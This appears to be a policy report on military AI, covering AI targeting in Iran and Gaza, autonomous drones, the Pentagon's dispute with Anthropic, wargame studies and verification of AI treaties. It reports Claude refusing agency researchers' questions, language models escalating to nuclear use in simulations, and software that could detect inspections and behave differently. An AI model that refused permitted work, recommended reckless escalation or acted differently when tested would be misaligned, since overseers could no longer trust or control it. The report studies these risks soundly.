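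Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays American newspapers, reports that about 20 people using the software did work that once took 2,000 analysts. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives the same numbers but attributes them to exercises before the war, so they may not apply to Iran. If 2,000 people worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, they could spend 48 hours of work on each, while 20 people could spend only 29 minutes. The smaller team would be as careful as the larger one only if the software did the checking that the other 1,980 people used to do.

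The worst known mistake of the war was a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit it. People familiar with the findings said the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had been separate from a neighbouring military site since about 2017, and its bright murals were visible in satellite images.

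No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who interpreted the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If old coordinates were the cause, the software could have worked as intended and still helped to kill the children, because it would have processed an outdated target as quickly as a correct one. An analyst with time to look at a recent image might have noticed the murals.

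Software's role is clearer in an earlier case, the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the Maven software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander ordered the strike, but might never have considered it without Maven's alert.

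Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. But the number of strikes it assisted is still classified, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, so the software may not be why civilian harm increased.

AI also helped in Iran with tasks other than choosing targets. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said it had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But faster strikes did not bring victory. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military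 success. Maven could help them hit more targets but could not assess whether doing so would end the war.

### Israeli target lists in Gaza

Israel has for years used AI to propose targets. Its Gospel system suggests buildings to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, up from about 50 per year previously.

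Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said a sample check had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

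At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed, but the military has not published records that would confirm or refute them. If the accounts are accurate, Lavender is the best-documented case of a machine effectively making decisions that were formally a person's.

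Israeli commanders still controlled the system. According to the officers, their superiors knew the error rate, accepted it, and allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The officers who approved individual strikes had little control over who was on the list, but senior commanders could have demanded longer checks or a shorter list.

### Drones in Ukraine

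In Ukraine, pilots still fly most attack drones by radio, but some drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to the pilot's chosen target, which protects them against jamming.

In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. These figures are battlefield estimates, not results from controlled tests, and they depend on how much jamming a drone meets.

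Claims of greater autonomy are harder to check. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight, but it had an interest in advertising its product's abilities. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from another company, Swarmer, in more than 100 operations. The drones coordinated with one another and decided which would strike first, but people chose the target area and authorised the attack.

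In Ukraine, control does pass to machines, usually after a person has chosen the target. The machine may have control for only a few seconds, but a civilian could walk into its path in that time.

### What outsiders know about China

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable evidence of how it uses AI in combat. Analysts rely on procurement notices, patents, military journals and publicly displayed equipment. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed such records and found that Chinese military buyers and researchers were interested in using DeepSeek's models for planning and for autonomous vehicles. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours.

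These records show what China's armed forces want and what researchers have tried, but not whether commanders use or trust the systems. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study of Chinese military journals found writers worrying about poor data, vulnerable networks and unreliable AI. China may be less willing to delegate to AI than its talk of "intelligentised" warfare suggests, or it may have systems that outsiders have not seen. American planners cannot tell which, while Chinese planners can read about the 13,000 targets in 38 days and conclude that they need something similar.

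### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

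The directive covers weapons, so its senior approval requirement does not apply to software that only proposes targets. A drone that chose its own targets would normally need this approval, but a system that chose the same targets and showed each one to an officer for 20 seconds would not, even if the officer never rejected any.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, fought over whether a supplier could set its own limits on military use of its AI. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to control fully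 autonomous weapons, though he did not argue that such weapons would always be wrong.

Hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. The military kept using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the war. One person familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the government might use its legal powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to cut off access.

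On 3 March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had misapplied the law and retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

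Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, whereas the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, but the court thought Anthropic's training of the model could still limit what the military did. Anthropic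 has challenged the ruling.

Both sides could claim to be protecting human control. Anthropic wanted to prevent machines from killing without a person's decision, and the Pentagon wanted its own officials, not a private company, to decide what its systems could do. The Pentagon was reasonably worried that a tool might refuse an order during a battle. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit on autonomy, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons.

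The dispute shows how quickly the military had come to depend on Claude, though not that the Pentagon planned to put the model in charge of such weapons. It also shows how little one company can do to restrain the military. By April the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements. Google had left Maven in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees protested, but it has since removed its ban on weapons work.

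### Whether people question the machine

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's recommendations protects civilians only if that person sometimes rejects them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much. This excessive trust levelled off among people with greater knowledge.

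The study suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers overconfident in it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study cannot show how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the US Army's Patriot air defences with the Navy's Aegis system. The Army encouraged crews to let Patriot run largely on its own, whereas the Navy expected its crews to decide how much to automate in each situation. The Army's approach contributed to the Patriot crews' mistakes in Iraq in 2003. The comparison suggests that training and doctrine affect how much people rely on a machine, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

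Armed forces could measure how well officers check an AI system's suggested targets by planting false ones among them during exercises. If officers rejected 95 out of 100 false targets, their approval would be a meaningful check, but if they rejected only five, they would effectively be leaving the decision to the system. Such results from a wartime targeting team would be more informative than any official's assurance that a human remains in the loop.

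### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that ranks targets may also come to advise on whether to escalate a war. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues developed an early test of how models might do this. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played eight invented nations in each run, choosing from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three situations, with ten runs of each. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models.

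Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce the escalation with simple changes. They repeated the experiment with one small model, scoring actions from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they made the model's answers less random, and to 2.76 when they told it to think about de-escalation before acting. Giving it a summary of research on escalation helped much less.

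They conclude that calls to restrict military use of language models are premature, but ten runs of each change with one small model are not enough to support that. The results show that a few words in a prompt can make a model much less aggressive. A military staff that wanted aggressive options could presumably use the same method to make a model more aggressive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The game occasionally made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the other side could not tell that this was an accident.

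At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen.

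Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more willing to escalate. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The prompts also encouraged risk by giving one leader a reputation for unpredictability and, in some scenarios, warning a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The results therefore partly reflect how models play bold leaders under time pressure.

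Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

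The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them in each game. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, at least one side would use them in about 47 per cent of games. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the difference, and the risk-taking leaders and growing violence in Payne's games may explain much of the rest.

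Inconsistency may be as serious a problem as aggression in a model that gives military advice. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency would not make a model safe, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it chose both non-escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model did.

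Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it is not necessarily bias.

### Models as arms racers

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would race or cooperate in 1,535 scenarios based on simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

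The table shows how often two copies of the same model reached the best joint outcome across all the scenarios of each type.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

Cobben and colleagues count racing in a prisoner's dilemma as a failure, but a minister who followed Claude's advice to cooperate while the rival accelerated would get the worst outcome in the scenario. A government might reasonably prefer an adviser that first asked whether the rival could be trusted. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because several models usually failed to cooperate even though, in that game, each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same.

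Presentation also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, models chose the self-interested move about 91 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator that recommended moves to both sides raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But in games of chicken, where a crash is the worst outcome for both players, letting them exchange messages raised the crash rate from 6 to 26 per cent; models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve.

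### What the simulations can show

Researchers need to compare models with people to know whether the models are unusually aggressive. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and gave the same decisions to language models. Payne, as well as Jensen and colleagues, summarise the result as showing that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shift with the scenario. However, the wargame used older models and had no nuclear options. Payne's own models played only against other models, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to their questions, so neither study shows whether people would have done better.

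Simulations are good at showing how a change in wording affects a model's advice, because researchers can keep everything else the same. They are much weaker evidence of how often a government using that model would go to war, because a model in a game has no citizens to lose and a real official could delay, consult allies or ask for more information. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests theories of international relations on groups of models, does not claim that the models behave like human leaders or states.

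Multiple-choice questions can also create disagreements that a negotiator would avoid. In Jensen and colleagues' arms control scenarios, some models refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers let models reject the listed options in a small sample of 24 answers, the models did so in 14, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

Payne's 21 games are too few to estimate the rate of rare events precisely. One of them ended in deliberate all-out war, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 24 per cent, even if the games were independent. The models also change quickly. Cobben and colleagues could not rerun two of their 15 models because the companies had withdrawn them. A military version of a model, with its own instructions and secret documents, might behave differently from any model in the published tests.

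### Gradual reliance and outright delegation

There is strong evidence that armed forces are gradually coming to rely on AI. American officers used Maven every day before and during the Iran war, and the Pentagon kept using Claude after deciding to ban it. Evidence that armed forces have delegated decisions outright is narrower. Machines control some drones in their final approach and some defences against incoming missiles, but there is no public evidence that any government lets a language model order an attack by itself. The simulations do not change this judgement, because they show what models recommend, not what commanders have allowed them to do.

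The figures from Iran suggest that officers can have time to check most targets proposed by AI, despite the common assumption that the speed of modern war will force militaries to leave these decisions to the software. Spending a full hour on each of the 13,000 targets would have taken about 340 hours of work a day, which 43 officers could have done in eight-hour shifts. A mobile missile launcher may move within an hour, but a building that was once part of a military base will still be there. For targets like that, a rushed approval is a choice about staffing and priorities, and a government could choose differently without giving up the software.

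## Can a rival's compliance be verified?

The Pentagon can read its own records to find out how carefully its officers check the targets that Maven proposes. If Chinese officials read those records, they would also learn how fast American forces can strike and what those forces look for. Most limits on AI raise this difficulty, because evidence that a government is complying usually reveals other information it would rather hide.

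### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep building weapons when an agreement to build fewer would leave them all better off. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let each side see enough to detect cheating without giving it a military advantage.

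A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can make agreement impossible. Suppose a deal would save two states a total of 4, and the inspecting state can give the other some of this as a reward for complying. The inspected state could gain 2 by cheating, but would lose its reward if caught. Spies alone would catch it 20 per cent of the time, so even a reward of the full 4 is too small, because the state would lose only 0.8 on average by cheating. Inspections raise the chance of catching it to 80 per cent, and a reward of 2.5 is then enough. But if the inspecting state also learns from the inspections how to win a war with smaller losses, it will want a larger share for keeping the peace. Once that knowledge is worth more than 1.5 to it, less than 2.5 is left for the reward, and no deal will hold.

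Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Its refusals kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

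The risk that an AI inspection will expose secrets depends on what inspectors examine. A thief with access to a data centre could copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives, whereas someone counting missiles could not take one away. Counting chips is much safer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a list of who owns computing power is less sensitive than a record of how its owners use it.

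Compliance is harder to verify for weapons. To confirm that a drone cannot attack without permission, inspectors would have to study its software, and might learn how it recognises a tank. They could then design a decoy to fool it.

States also want to limit military competition without losing a technology's civilian benefits, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe examine in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they argue that verification has historically succeeded under these conditions. The second condition looks doubtful because leading AI companies train new models and serve customers on the same kinds of chips, and can move many of those chips from one job to the other.

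The trade-off may be less severe at some times than at others. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman finds that political upheaval within a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Washington and Beijing might therefore come to accept an agreement they would refuse today, even if inspection technology does not improve.

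### What inspectors would have to rule out

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, one for each way a state might cheat. The state might lie about what a declared data centre had computed, or report the work truthfully and hope inspectors missed that it broke a rule. It might also run undeclared work on declared chips, or hide a whole data centre. A cheating government will choose whichever method is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching three of these methods but a 30 per cent chance of catching the fourth, their chance of catching that government would be only about 30 per cent.

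The main ways to verify compliance differ in how much they reveal and how soon governments could use them. This table combines findings from Baker and colleagues and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Method | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggling, secret production, unrecorded older chips | Who owns chips and where | Physical counts possible now |
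| Satellite images and power use | Large hidden data centres | Building underground or using many small sites | Little that rivals cannot already see | Possible now |
| Inspections and cameras | Added or removed chips, hidden rooms | Using a site that inspectors do not know about | Layout and equipment | Possible now |
| Security features in chips | What each chip computed | Design flaws or deliberate back doors | Code and data, if the security fails | Needs major development |
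| Devices that record data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Hidden connections, encryption | Samples of code and data | Needs major development |
| Power and heat sensors beside chips | Large undeclared use of known chips | Doing declared work more efficiently than inspectors assume | Patterns of use | Needs further development |
| Re-running part of a computation | False accounts of training | Forged records | Code and data, to a guarded computer | Limited experiments |
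| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Using a small, loyal team | Whatever employees disclose | Possible soon |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Secrecy and deception | Whatever spies obtain | Already in use |

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a developer can hide data centres or spread training across many of them. Inspectors could start by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that nobody removes them.

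Chips might later report their own locations. Servers around the world would send a chip messages and time its replies. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths, the chip can be no more than about 400 kilometres away. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. A smuggler could make it seem nearer only by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting it in another device near the server, so location checks depend on how well the chip protects its key.

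*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks are among the closest to being ready for use, and Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce them in about a year. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement, but China would probably not accept a system run by the US Commerce Department. A system for monitoring an agreement would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself.

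Satellites, including those with infrared cameras, can help find large data centres, and so can records of unusual electricity use. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement because a state could put a data centre underground or under water. But that would make secrecy harder in other ways. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, and a state that hired one would also have to trust its employees to keep the secret.

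### Finding out what the chips are doing

A state that knows where a rival's chips are still can't tell whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved low-level software, which could keep a signed record of what the chip computed. A related technology, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a test on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools.

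A pilot among willing partners is a much easier test than an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. A government would have many more resources than the student and might control the chipmaker. The United States would have to trust Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Engineers could take a sample of chips apart layer by layer to look for hidden circuits. If they found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

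Chips could also be designed to work only with a permit. This would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but whoever issued the permits could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Devices beside the chips could be simpler and easier for both governments to inspect. Some would record only a random sample of the data that chips exchange, because a single device recording all of it might fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Researchers have not found a way to prove from these samples that the chips did only the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that would not require a processor both sides trust. It would supply raw evidence of what the chips had done, but inspectors would still have to check that the work matched the declaration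 and was allowed.

Power and heat sensors reveal less, but they are less precise. AI chips may run at anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips declares work that would occupy all of them at 40 per cent of that speed. If its engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, the work needs only 8,000 chips, leaving 2,000 free for something else. If inspectors assumed 50 per cent to be safe, a company that achieved only 40 would seem to be hiding 2,000 chips.

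Inspectors could also re-run parts of a declared computation. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and inspectors could repeat the work between two copies and compare the results. If a company divided its record into 1,000 segments and forged 5 per cent of them, re-running 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding a forgery. But if the company joined the records of two genuine training runs, only one segment would contain the flaw, and 60 checks would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that need less computing and cover every segment. Results can also differ slightly when the record is honest, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

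To protect the company's secrets, inspectors would do this work on a small group of computers guarded by both governments. The inspecting state would supply the computers, and the inspected state would make sure that only a short answer, such as pass or fail, left the building, so each could watch for the cheating it feared most.

A cryptographic proof could reduce the need for this trust. It lets one party show that it followed an agreed calculation without revealing the data, and the other can check the proof quickly. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original work, because software has to turn every step into a much larger set of equations. If proving took 500,000 times as much computing, for example, a calculation that kept one chip busy for a second would take the same chip nearly six days to prove. Proving a training run on 16,000 chips would take 8 billion similar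 chips if the proof had to be ready when the training finished. Proofs might therefore be practical for small checks but not for training a large model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate, which would reveal almost nothing about a company's models. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. A written answer might take up a few thousand bytes, while training a model with 100 billion parameters could require some 200 billion bytes of updates at each step. The group could therefore answer users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The limit could work with minor changes to existing equipment, though developers might get around it by finding ways to train with much less communication.

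Scher and Thiergart say most of the other technical methods still need years of research. Baker and colleagues think governments could evade these methods until engineers have built them and experts have tried hard to break them. Funding has been small. In 2024 a grant-maker gave $4.1 million for research on one leading family of monitoring devices, about the price of 137 H100 chips.

### Asking the people who work there

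Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be about 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be about 18 per cent.

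Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also ask employees whether the company's declarations matched what they knew, which might expose a lie even if no employee understood the whole scheme. Rewards could encourage people to come forward, though inspectors would have to check their claims independently to discourage false accusations.

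These methods need little new technology and would help protect the other methods, since a state would need people to tamper with chips or sensors. But AI may reduce the number of people who need to know. If 20 engineers can direct AI systems that do the work of several hundred, a government can choose the 20 for loyalty and watch them closely.

### How small a forbidden project could become

An illustrative calculation shows why a treaty that inspectors can enforce today may be much harder to enforce in a few years. Suppose a state wants to train a forbidden model with 10²⁶ operations in 180 days. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that. Over 180 days, each chip performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so the state needs about 16,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 22 megawatts, roughly as much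 as 18,000 American homes.

If the computing power needed for the same model falls by two-thirds each year, the rate mentioned earlier, the model needs a ninth as many operations after two years. The table assumes that the chips themselves do not improve. Its last column gives the number of chips that inspectors would have to check at random, from a complete list of a million, for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that the state has diverted to the secret project.

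| Years from now | Chips needed | Power | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts | About 290 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 2.5 megawatts | About 2,600 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3 megawatts | About 23,000 |

A site that draws 22 megawatts would be hard to build without leaving traces, but a load of 2.5 megawatts could belong to an ordinary factory. The state might not even need a hidden site, because the 2,000 chips that the company in the earlier example freed by improving its software would be enough. After four years, the project would fit in a small building.

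The treaty's limit would also have to fall, because developers could legally train a much better model each year if it stayed at 10²⁶ operations. If the limit fell to a third of its previous value each year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, eventually including those in universities and private computers. Baker and colleagues note that 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s.

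They conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a given capability forever. But it could help governments anticipate the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. Limits on chip production and on research into better algorithms could give them more time to prepare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify the limits on research, and warns that work on verification could guide people who want to evade it. Even without that help, limits on research are easier to evade than limits on training, because a scientist can work out a new algorithm with little equipment.

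### How quickly a state could break out

A state might also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With 16,000 chips, it would need 180 days to train the forbidden model, which would give its rivals time to respond. If the treaty let it keep 160,000 chips for permitted work, it would need about 18 days, assuming the larger group worked as efficiently. Two years later, better algorithms could cut the 18 days to two.

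Perfect inspections would let rivals know of a breakout on its first day, but would not lengthen any of these times. A state that could start from a nearly complete model would need even less time. To prevent breakout, a treaty therefore has to limit how many chips a state owns, how fast they can work together, or how close its permitted models are to the forbidden ones. The interval between checks also matters, because inspectors who came every three months could arrive long after an 18-day training run had ended.

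### Checking that a person approved a strike

Monitoring large data centres would do little to verify human control of weapons because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, small AI models may be enough for narrow military uses. A rule that a person must approve each strike would also be hard to verify, because it concerns software, which technicians can replace in minutes.

An army could use records to try to prove its compliance. Whenever an officer approved a strike, a computer could calculate a short code from a record of the approval and send the code to the rival. The code would reveal nothing about the target. If inspectors later saw the record, they could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the record. To avoid revealing how many strikes it approved, the army could send codes at fixed times, including some for empty records.

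The codes would prevent an army from inventing an approval after a mistake. They would not prove that a person had pressed the button, and an army could leave some strikes out of its records. Even complete records would not rule out rushed approvals. The time spent on each target and the share of targets rejected would help expose rushed approvals, but would also reveal to an enemy how quickly the army makes decisions.

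Tests have a different weakness. Inspectors could choose a drone at random, cut its radio link and see whether it attacked a target anyway, but they would learn only how that drone behaved with the software it had that day. An army could reinstall its wartime software when the inspectors left, or write software that recognised a test and behaved differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that reduced their emissions when they detected an official test, and regulators took years to discover it.

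The size and structure of an army are harder to change. If it plans to make 10,000 drone attacks in an hour and has 50 people to approve them, each person has 18 seconds per attack. Allowing two minutes per attack would require about 330 people, along with their control stations and radio links, all of which inspectors could count in peacetime. A shortage would be strong evidence that the army planned to let machines decide, but a sufficient number would not prove that it used them. Inspectors might also check whether a drone had a processor that could recognise targets, though such processors are cheap, have many legitimate uses and are easy to add.

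Observers could watch commanders during exercises. European countries, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed during the Cold War to invite foreign observers to large military exercises. Observers could also ask operators how they normally worked, and operators could report a violation in private. But an army can behave differently in an exercise than in a war, and no government would let an enemy's officers into its command centre during a war.

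A government that wants to be believed could therefore use hardware where possible. A weapon might need a physical key or a separate authorisation circuit to fire, and removing these from thousands of weapons would take longer than deleting a line of code. This is most practical for nuclear weapons, because there are fewer of them and a short delay is often acceptable. It would still be hard to prove that engineers had not built another way to launch them. Neither government has described any such checks for the understanding on human involvement that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

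### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Baker and colleagues, governments declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks that these declarations are correct and complete. Inspectors examine buildings during construction for hidden rooms and pipes, and install tamper-evident cameras. If the figures do not add up, they may have to remeasure a facility's entire stock. Even this mature inspection system depends partly on national intelligence services, which have often alerted the agency to violations.

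The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Inspection is difficult because vaccine laboratories can use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, and companies fear losing trade secrets. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

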